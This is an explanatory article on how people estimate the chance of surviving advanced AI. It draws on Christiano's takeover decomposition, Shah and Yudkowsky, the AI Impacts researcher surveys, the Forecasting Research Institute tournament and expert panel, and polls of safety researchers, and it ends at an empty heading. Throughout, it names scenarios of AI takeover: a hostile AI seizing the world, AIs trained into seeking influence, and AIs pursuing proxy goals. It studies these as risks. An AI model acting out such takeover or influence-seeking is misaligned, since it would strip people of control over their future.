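# Optimist and pessimist estimates of surviving advanced AI, and what the disagreement means for research priorities

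## What a survival estimate measures

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Many researchers who study that prospect think it could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of the future's potential value. They worry mostly about misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, but also about wars or dictatorships that powerful AI would make easier. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks that matter morally at least about as much as extinction.

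A survival estimate is one person's probability that humanity gets through the arrival of advanced AI without such a catastrophe. In conversation, people usually quote the complement, p(doom), so a p(doom) of 10% means a survival estimate of 90%. Estimates cover almost the whole scale. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, published in March 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander listed some well-known p(doom) figures: 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, 3% for the philosopher William MacAskill, 35% for the forecaster Eli Lifland, and apparently above 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger. Alexander also gave 50% for the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, but noted that Karnofsky had answered "a somewhat related question". Many other published estimates need that caveat but don't include it.

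Comparisons of survival estimates often include four groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has long been known for very low estimates. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University centre that closed in 2024, studied many kinds of threats to humanity. AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable systems and also employ many safety researchers. Professional forecasters estimate the probability of events in many subjects, and the best of them have a measured record of accuracy on questions that have since been resolved.

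### Which outcome, and from what cause

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, published estimates in 2023 for several versions of the question. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces them. In the table, "powerful AI" means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The figures in the last column come from subtraction.

| Outcome | How the figure adds up | Probability | Implied chance of avoiding it |
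|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 15% from AI that humans build, 7% from smarter AI that those systems build later | 22% | 78% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 11% through takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 20% | 80% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without takeover, 15% other ways of going wrong | 46% | 54% |

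So the same person could truthfully have given a survival estimate of either 80% or 54% at the same time. The last row comes closest to existential catastrophe in the sense used here. Its final 15 percentage points cover futures in which people survive and no AI seizes control, but humanity drives itself crazy, sets up a permanent dystopia or makes commitments it cannot undo.

Press coverage leaves out most of this. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* reported a podcast interview in which Christiano gave "something like a 10-20 percent chance" of a takeover with many or most humans dead. A reader who saw that headline before the 46% figure might think his fears had more than doubled, when he had only answered a broader question.

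A survival estimate also depends heavily on whether the question is about takeover or death. Takeover amounts to disempowerment, humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. Christiano gives it a 22% probability, but only 11 of those percentage points also count towards most people dying within the decade. Others see little difference between the two outcomes. A participant in the discussion of *Concrete reasons for hope about AI* expects comprehensive disempowerment to bring extinction within decades, so which outcome a survey asks about would hardly affect their answer.

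Drastic loss of value is the hardest outcome to define, because it depends on what one thinks the future ought to contain, and no other choice of definition affects an estimate as much. In the comments under Bergal's post *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, a reader asked Shah, who now works on technical AGI safety at DeepMind, how likely a ruinous outcome was if humans survived. Shah would not settle on a figure. Leaving misaligned AI aside, he could imagine saying more than 90% if humanity's "actual" values are exactly what people would settle on after one specific kind of reflection, and about 0% under an extreme form of moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people think.

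Estimates also differ in which deaths they attribute to AI. Christiano's 9% for deaths without takeover includes wars that are not AI rebellions but that AI made more destructive, and some people would attribute those deaths to war instead. An estimate for all causes together, including pandemics and nuclear weapons, measures something different again. It can even have the opposite policy implication, because someone who thinks AI is fairly safe and the other dangers are large may want AI sooner, in the hope that it will help with them.

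### By what date, and on what condition

An estimate with a deadline mixes a belief about danger with a belief about timelines, the dates by which a person expects AGI. If one ignores harm from weaker systems, the relation is

P(catastrophe by year T) = P(AGI by T) × P(catastrophe by T, given AGI by T).

In *My AI Opinions*, for example, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. Someone who accepts that estimate and is certain that AGI would kill everyone on arrival has a p(doom) of only 50% for 2034. A more demanding definition of AGI would push back its expected arrival and lower that figure, even if the person thought AGI was just as dangerous. Christiano avoided this problem by counting ten years from the invention of powerful AI, so his ten-year figures aren't tied to a calendar date.

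What a survival estimate measures depends as much on the human effort it assumes as on the dates it covers. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), from an interview that August, gives the full wording of a much-cited estimate. Before taking other researchers' opinions into account, Shah put an "extremely rough" 90% on advanced AI not causing human extinction by adversarially optimizing against humans, even without additional intervention from current longtermists. (Longtermists give great weight to the effects of present choices on the far future, and many of them fund or do AI safety work.) By "adversarially optimizing" he meant that the AI pursues a goal that conflicts with what humans want, so the figure doesn't cover misuse of obedient AI. Bergal's summary gives the estimate as a 90% chance "that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention", which omits the restriction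 to one kind of catastrophe.

Shah later compared his estimate with that of Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* estimates existential risks. Shah put the risk at 1 in 10 and Ord put it at 1 in 5, but they used different conditions. Ord assumed that AGI arrives this century and allowed for efforts to reduce the risk, while Shah assumed no effort by longtermists. Shah supposed that such effort might halve the risk, which lowered his estimate to 1 in 20. Matching the conditions therefore widened the gap from a factor of two to a factor of four.

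He did not think the factor of four meant much, though. He wrote that at another time of day, or with slightly different wording, he might have said 80% or 95% instead of 90%. Those answers imply a risk of 20% or 5%, so his own estimate could vary by about as much as it differed from Ord's.

### Optimist compared with whom?

Bergal called Shah's 90% estimate "unusually large". When a reader asked for evidence, she said it was her impression from conversations, mostly with people in the San Francisco Bay Area who worried about AI risk. Shah then said in the same thread that he was pessimistic about worlds in which AI capability jumps suddenly, and that accounting for them would perhaps raise his risk estimate from 5% to 9%.

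Shah's answer shows that an optimist is someone whose survival estimate is higher than those of the people they are compared with. He wrote that he would not be surprised if the median risk estimate among MIRI researchers were around 50%, and he thought the people who cited him as an optimist had estimates like that in mind. At FHI, he expected that "even at 5%" he would count as one of the pessimists, though Ord was more pessimistic still. These were guesses about colleagues, made years ago, but even if they were wrong, the same person can be an optimist in one group and a pessimist in another.

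The label can also be mistaken for a description of temperament. Shah's survival estimate was high, but he thought a sensible world would hold the risk below 1%, and he gave the gap between that and his own 10% as his reason for working on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the aims people intend. Yudkowsky expected humanity to lose, but by his own account his essay "Death with Dignity" was about fighting for changes in humanity's log-odds of survival. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and log-odds are the logarithm of that. Going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 50% to 67%, so both steps are about the same size in log-odds.

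A survival estimate is also different from confidence in one's own plan. Shah gave a 95% chance of avoiding extinction by misaligned AI. He put the chance at 90% even without any work by longtermists, mainly because he expected AI to develop gradually and ordinary researchers to fix problems as they appeared. He expected work by longtermists, his own community, to add the other five points. A researcher who thinks disaster is nearly certain by default, but that her own method will probably prevent it, might also report 95%. A funder who learned that her method had failed should become much more worried if he had been relying on her estimate, but only a little more worried if he had been relying on Shah's.

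### Should anyone quote p(doom)?

Yudkowsky would like people to stop quoting a probability of doom. In a 2025 thread, which *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reprints in full, he compared the habit to an earlier fashion for trading AI timelines at parties. He had five objections. A useful probability of doom depends on what people do, and the usual figure leaves that out. People who give the same number may have very different views of how things work. The underlying intuitions are rough log-odds, and forcing them into figures may damage a person's thinking. Most people lack the elementary training in calibration (matching stated probabilities to how often things happen) that would make their number meaningful. And in practice the number works as "some sort of weird astrological sign", a badge of identity that makes it harder to think about the facts. He would rather ask people what minimum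 policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

He has held part of this view since at least 2008, when he advised against inventing probabilities by non-numerical means. The discussion under the same post quotes that advice: "Numbers should come from numbers." *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a similar position. It calls the term actively harmful to discussion of the risk, and its first complaint is that the term's meaning is unclear.

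Critics outside the safety community object to the estimates themselves. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that an AI catastrophe has no such reference class, though it concedes that the two cases differ in degree rather than kind. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* accepts probabilities that forecasters can check against outcomes over time, but denies that a 15% chance of AI wiping out humanity is a statement about the world at all. Both are right that nobody can score these estimates against a record of outcomes. Any precise figure therefore deserves distrust, including a reassuring one, since a 0.1% risk is as hard to check as a 90% risk.

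The main reply is that people have to make decisions in the meantime. One commenter on Yudkowsky's thread thought it would be "crazy" to discuss AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line probability for it. This commenter most wanted estimates of the chance of a bad outcome given certain facts about how misaligned the systems turn out to be, and given a certain strategy for dealing with them. Another pointed out that separate numbers let a person check their beliefs against each other, and asked for a defence of Yudkowsky's position that weighed this benefit against the harm. The closest the thread came to such a defence was an analogy with averages. Two people who both report an average of seven will assume they agree, though the figures behind their averages may not overlap at all. This is a good reason to ask what an estimate is based on, but a weaker reason to refuse to give one.

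Yudkowsky's replacement question also has problems. Commenters asked whether he meant a treaty or one government's policy, and whether "prevent" meant cutting the chance of extinction to 50%, 10% or 1%. Until he specifies the level, the question still depends on an unstated probability. But it does make people say what they would do, which p(doom) alone doesn't.

The two sides disagree less than the tone of the thread suggests. Yudkowsky's first complaint is that the number should depend on what people do, and his critics prefer numbers that do. Hardly anyone in the exchange defends a lone percentage with no outcome, date or condition attached. The post that reprints the thread recommends at least separating the danger of building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the danger all things considered. One reader objected that nobody will build it with present techniques, so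 the first figure may be too high. The post also recommends giving a range, because people mean different things by "probably" and "very unlikely". Shah's 80 to 95% is such a range, and it is more informative than the widely quoted 90%.

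## What machine learning researchers and forecasters say

Christiano, Shah and Yudkowsky have all spent years on the dangers of AI, so their estimates can't show what the rest of the field expects. Two organisations have tried to find out. AI Impacts, the research group that interviewed Shah, has surveyed machine learning researchers four times since 2016. It invites researchers who have published at leading venues, whatever they think about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has put similar questions to experts and to superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions.

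### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news account. About 10% of them (2,052) replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

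Respondents who received the general question about extinction estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Other respondents received one of two variants. Of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions, 51% gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The wording leaves out outcomes in which people stay in charge but waste most of the future's potential, so these answers cover somewhat less than existential catastrophe.

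*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 round, which was the largest, with 2,778 respondents. The table compares answers to the general question in the last three rounds. The "HLMI date" is the year by which respondents, taken together, gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

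| Round | Researchers contacted | Response rate | HLMI date | Median risk | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 4,300 | 17% | 2060 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 15% | 2047 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 10% | 2042 | 10% | 18.3% |

The median doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but most of the jump probably comes from people's habit of answering in round numbers. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, already gave 10% or more, so a small shift was enough to double the median. The mean, averaged over all three versions, rose only from about 16.6% to 18.2%, and part of that rise could come from a change in who replied. Researchers' timelines for HLMI have shortened by 18 years since 2022, but as a group they don't think AI is much more dangerous than they did.

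The respondents also differ widely, which the averages don't show. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles for December 2024 as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

A median is even less informative about the spread of opinion when many people answer zero. In 2022 AI Impacts also asked about the long-run effects of HLMI, and the median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5%. A quarter of respondents answered 0% and 48% answered 10% or more, so only about a quarter gave answers in between, including the median answer of 5%. If everyone who answered 10% or more had answered 90% instead, the median would still have been 5%. The mean is therefore better for giving each respondent's opinion equal weight, though the median is safer if the highest answers may be careless.

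### Hopeful researchers who still fear extinction

For the question about long-run effects, respondents are told to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, 68% put more probability on the good outcomes than on the bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%.

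A researcher can consistently think a good outcome is more likely than a bad one and still see a serious risk of an extremely bad one. She might put 35% on extremely good, 30% on good, 15% on neutral, 10% on bad and 10% on extremely bad. She then thinks good outcomes are more than three times as likely as bad ones, but gives a one-in-ten chance to something like extinction. Multiplying the two survey percentages shows that about a third of all respondents were hopeful overall and also put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome.

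Pessimists had mixed expectations too. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Grace and colleagues concluded that a single scale from optimism to pessimism can't represent these views. A researcher's survival estimate is therefore hard to infer from whether she is hopeful about AI.

A survey that makes people choose one outcome loses this information. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. Of these, 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect to be fairly or very good, and 9.7% expected it to be extremely negative. The researcher in the example would presumably have chosen one of the good options, so the results would not have shown her 10%.

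The risk estimates also do not translate into agreement about policy. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, 34% of respondents would have felt most optimistic about humanity's future with faster AI progress over the next five years, 34% with slower progress and 29% with the current speed. They agreed more on research, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety work a higher priority.

### How wording changes the answers

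AI Impacts assigns the versions of its extinction question at random, so differences between the answers show the effect of wording. The general version covers extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances, while another covers only cases caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The narrower outcome can't be more probable than the general one, which includes it. But in 2023 the narrower version had a median answer of 10%, against 5% for the general version, and a mean of 19.4%, against 16.2%. The 2022 answers differed in the same direction, and the 2023 samples were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The remaining version restricts the general question to the next 100 years, and its mean was 14.4%, lower than the general version's, as it should be.

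The answer format seems to matter even more. When the 2023 respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, they gave the extremely bad one 9% on average. The same pool of people averaged 16.2% on the general extinction question. The first figure should logically be higher, since extremely bad outcomes include extinction and the five-way question assumes that HLMI gets built. Asking people to split 100% across a list of outcomes appears to have cut the figure by almost half.

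Timelines depend on wording in the same way. In 2024 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, they answered 2098. An occupation is presumably made up of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to justify. Answers also depend on whether the survey asks for a year or a probability. In 2023, people who were given probabilities and asked for years put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, while people who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

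Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in 2023, which Grace and colleagues cite as a warning about their own results. College graduates estimated the existential risk from AI under two forms of the question, and the estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower among people who had seen example odds for other unlikely events. Six orders of magnitude is the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. Grace and colleagues thought that researchers' expertise and mathematical training might partly protect them from this effect. They also noted that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, which would be odd if careful thought sharply lowered them.

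Surveys can find very little concern about existential risk when they ask an open-ended question. Portfolio mentions another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with a median estimate of 10%, because a person may worry more about something more likely or more immediate. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

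### Who answers, and who declines

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and would rather see money go to research that assesses each risk and benefit.

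Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should find out. She answered the suspicion that funding from effective altruist organisations had influenced the questions by saying that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI causing extinction.

Dietterich's complaint that the survey assumes HLMI will arrive is fair for the question on long-run effects. It doesn't apply to the three extinction questions, which ask about future AI without that assumption, and their medians were no lower. His complaint about careless answers is harder to answer, and the wording effects support it. Grace's defence works for the more modest claim that some people working in AI worry about extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written in October 2025, she pointed out that people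 used to deny this, and that even rough guesses from thousands of researchers prove them wrong. She described the figures as rough estimates that should prompt more dedicated analysis rather than action on the exact numbers.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it, because it asked about extinction without specifying any mechanism. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that the respondents were therefore more junior than the field as a whole, and criticised the survey for omitting conferences on AI ethics. Portfolio adds that the 2024 round probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

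The most common worry about the surveys is that people who fear AI are more likely to answer. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few people quit when extinction came up. The strongest evidence against this bias is that respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so people already very worried about AI can't have produced the headline figure. However, a person who has never considered the question may write 5% just to mean "unlikely".

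The people who replied to the survey also differed somewhat from those invited. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 survey, Korzekwa and co-authors reported that most groups responded at similar rates. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often and gave higher risk figures, so their lower response rate would have lowered the estimates.

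These checks do not show how the 85% who did not respond in 2023 would have answered. Grace has acknowledged this limitation since the first survey. In *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, Grace (2017) presented the 2016 answers of 355 researchers and wrote that nearly four times as many had not answered and that nobody knew their views.

A survey of the audience at a public Harvard University event on AI existential risk gives an idea of how bad self-selection can get. The organisers asked nearly the same question as AI Impacts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% before the event began, compared with 5% for the 2023 researchers. The Harvard question added a condition that AI development goes "unimpeded" and was asked more than two years later, but the gap is so wide that most of it probably reflects who chooses to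 attend such an event.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Surveys collect quick answers that respondents have no reason to examine. In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a slower exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. The superforecasters had qualified by forecasting accurately in earlier competitions on geopolitical and economic questions. The institute found experts by approaching university departments, companies and organisations that study existential risk, so some of them had chosen their careers because they were worried. Unlike authors at a machine learning conference, the experts aren't a neutral sample.

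Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years, and for explanations that others found persuasive. Accuracy prizes for forecasts about 2100 would come too late to motivate anyone, so for those questions the institute rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say, on the theory that the best way to do so is to work out the answer oneself.

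The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction before 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Extinction here meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained alive. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the experts' median was 12%, nearly six times the superforecasters' 2.13%.

Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Participants had time, money at stake and access to each other's reasons, which rules out the simplest explanation, that one side had never heard the other's case. The disagreement may still be resolvable, since people may have argued only briefly about the points that mattered most. The institute later set up a longer collaboration between sceptical and concerned forecasters to find those points.

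Individual answers varied much more than the two medians. Even without the seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th to 95th percentiles ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Retellings tend to omit all of this. For instance, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says the tournament put extinction from AI this century "near 3 per cent", which is only the experts' answer.

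### The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

The institute now surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the same threshold as in the tournament. This time it described two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers.

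| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Combining the table's estimates into one requires a view on timelines. Someone who thought these two futures were equally likely, and the only ones possible, would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. The estimates can also be roughly compared with those from 2022, when the tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance to the same kind of catastrophe without assuming rapid progress. The panel's median expert gives 10% even when assuming rapid progress. Experts may have become less worried, but the panel has different members, which could easily account for the change.

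These figures differ from p(doom) because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people, and a takeover with few deaths wouldn't count. In September 2026, Bloomberg asked whether AI would kill everyone and cited this panel as the best attempt at an answer it knew of. Bloomberg concluded that AI probably won't but that the odds remain worrying, a view that Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* relayed to Greek readers.

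In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity, while others were less sure the rules would come in time. This disagreement is a likely crux, since two people can expect the same accidents and still give very different estimates of the final outcome.

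Superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. The low extinction figures that superforecasters gave in 2022 therefore seem to reflect doubt that serious harm would lead to human extinction, rather than a general belief that AI is harmless.

Headlines often blur that step, because researchers use "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. In a study that MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative published in June 2026, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of catastrophe by that year at 1% at most. But as IDM explains, the MIT study counted anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, as well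 as civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The institute's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million people.

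## What AI safety researchers say in surveys and informal polls

People who work on AI safety tend to give higher probabilities of catastrophe than machine learning researchers and forecasters do. The latest survey of them was conducted in February 2026, before that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. The organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%.

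Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine of the 59 answers were 70% or higher. The median attendee was about as worried as a machine learning researcher at the 75th percentile in AI Impacts' latest survey.

The summit question doesn't mention AI, though, so the answers should include pandemics and nuclear war. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the side effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, but didn't assume it would make the future bad. Another wouldn't count it as disempowerment if humanity deliberately handed over to a successor species that keeps many human values. So subtracting 25% from 100% doesn't give a survival estimate in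 the sense used here, though it probably comes close for many attendees.

The organisers also asked about AGI, which they defined as AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median attendee gave it a 50% chance of existing by 2033. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give somewhat higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

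### Where the attendees wanted more effort

The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into addressing each kind of danger "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The strongest agreement was on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. It scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort on it. Work on "better futures", which aims to make a surviving civilisation go well, scored +0.51.

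Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, a surprising result for this audience. Almost all of the negative lean came from attendees who expected AGI after 2032, who leaned clearly towards spending less on misaligned AI. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more.

Attendees could also pick up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US were the most common choices. Technical AI safety research came tenth out of 14, chosen by 15%. Because the question was about additional resources, some attendees who didn't choose technical research may still think it matters most but already gets its share. One respondent said they had answered the question about dangers mainly by what seemed most neglected.

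A critic in the online discussion of the results made a similar point about the −0.14 average. An attendee who imagined a growing budget could mark everything up, while one who imagined a fixed budget had to mark something down. If attendees split between the two, a slightly negative average for a well-funded danger is weak evidence of how much they feared it.

The same critic's more serious objection was that the attendees came from one cluster of opinion, centred on effective altruism and a few shared offices in Berkeley and Oxford. Prominent members of that cluster had written memos urging more attention to AI-enabled human takeover, and the organisers put them on the reading list. The organisers then polled the attendees and described the result as agreement among leaders and key thinkers in the field. The critic guessed that the cluster accounts for perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential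 risk and AI safety.

The organiser accepted that the event selects for a certain outlook and that some people answered after reading the memos. He replied that a ranking by attendees' votes soon replaced the reading list, and that memos on the dangers of obedient AI did well in it. He added that many attendees had thought about these questions before, and he believed many had filled in the survey before reading anything, though he said he didn't have the full data. This is a fair defence of the risk estimates, which people in this field usually form over years, but a weaker one of the resource answers, because the memos argued for the priority that ranked first.

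Another commenter listed five groups outside the cluster: MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning, researchers who study AI as a social problem with many actors, and people around Anthropic. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of these were decently represented.

### Two surveys of safety organisations

Other surveys went to the staff of particular organisations, which makes it easier to see who was asked. Bensinger ran one in May 2021 while working at MIRI and reported it in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). He wrote to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, FHI, DeepMind, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, along with people who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied.

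Bensinger asked two questions about how likely it is that the future will be worth drastically less than it could have been. The first was about a loss caused by humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research. He told people to compare the real future with one in which ten thousand top researchers had worked on safety for the equivalent of 200 years before AGI. The second was about a loss caused by AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". The median answer was 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, with means of about 30% and 40%.

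Some respondents gave very different answers to the two questions. One put 20% on the research question and 90% on the misalignment question, because they thought technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Others expected somebody to find a solution, but expected the company building the AI to apply it badly or not at all. So someone can give a low answer to the research question and still be deeply pessimistic. Several respondents weren't sure what "drastically less than it could have been" covered, since a wonderful future could still fall far short of the best one.

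The averages also obscure a difference between MIRI and other organisations. Five of the 27 people who named their employer worked at MIRI. Their mean answer to the research question was 70%, compared with about 19% for the others. On the misalignment question, the means were 80% and 28%. Five people are a small sample, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance, and it fits Shah's guess about MIRI's reputation for pessimism.

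In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would give more than 10% probability to a claim much like the research question in his later survey. Of the 19 survey respondents who named one of those employers, 11 (58%) did so. Among technical researchers, 10 of 15 did. He attributed the shortfall partly to changes in the field since 2017, but also took it as a reason to doubt his original prediction.

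An optimistic reader, whose own answer to the research question was about 4%, underestimated how worried the respondents were, whereas a pessimist had overestimated his colleagues' worry. Before the results came out, the optimist predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6%, both less than half the actual figures. These guesses were too low both for MIRI and for everyone else. Two forecasts can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason to prefer even a small survey to one person's impression of what "the field" thinks.

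Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had run a larger survey in August 2020. They wrote to 135 researchers at a dozen organisations, including MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy but not OpenAI or DeepMind, and to some independent researchers. Seventy-five replied. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time was 10%, and the mean was 23%. For the next 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%.

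They also asked about a world in which effective altruists, rationalists and longtermists did no further work on AI safety and governance. The median estimate rose to 25% and the mean to 32%. Like Shah, the respondents as a group thought their own community's work would remove a substantial part of the risk.

The respondents agreed much less about how the catastrophe would happen. Clarke and his colleagues asked them to assume that one had occurred and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a catch-all. The scenarios were:

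- a single hostile AI that quickly becomes able to take over the world
- many AIs that training has accidentally taught to seek influence
- AIs that pursue easily measured goals in place of what people care about
- a war that AI made worse
- deliberate misuse

The median for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, while the catch-all category had a median of 20%. The three scenarios with misaligned AI together had a median of 50%. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, so two researchers who both gave 10% for catastrophe might have feared different events. Most respondents weren't confident in these estimates, with a median self-rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

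### Why the 2021 figures were so much higher

Clarke and colleagues asked about every way AI could cause an existential catastrophe, including war and misuse. Bensinger's misalignment question covered only some of these, so the answers should have been lower, but their mean was 40%, compared with 23% in Clarke and colleagues' survey nine months earlier. People who had worked on both surveys tried to explain the gap in the discussion that followed.

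MIRI's share of the respondents accounts for some of the gap between the two surveys. In Bensinger's survey, 19% of those who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with one person in 43, or 2%, in the 2020 survey. Reducing MIRI's share to 2% while keeping each group's 2021 average lowers the mean for the misalignment question from about 37% to 29%, which removes perhaps half of the gap.

The answer format may explain more of the difference. Clarke and colleagues offered a list of probabilities that started at 0.0001%, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which can make small numbers look like the normal answer. Bensinger let people write in their own number, but his respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high, and some may have had his earlier forecast in mind. The rest could be chance, since both samples were small. Nobody in the exchange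 claimed to have fully explained the difference.

### What alignment researchers believe about each other

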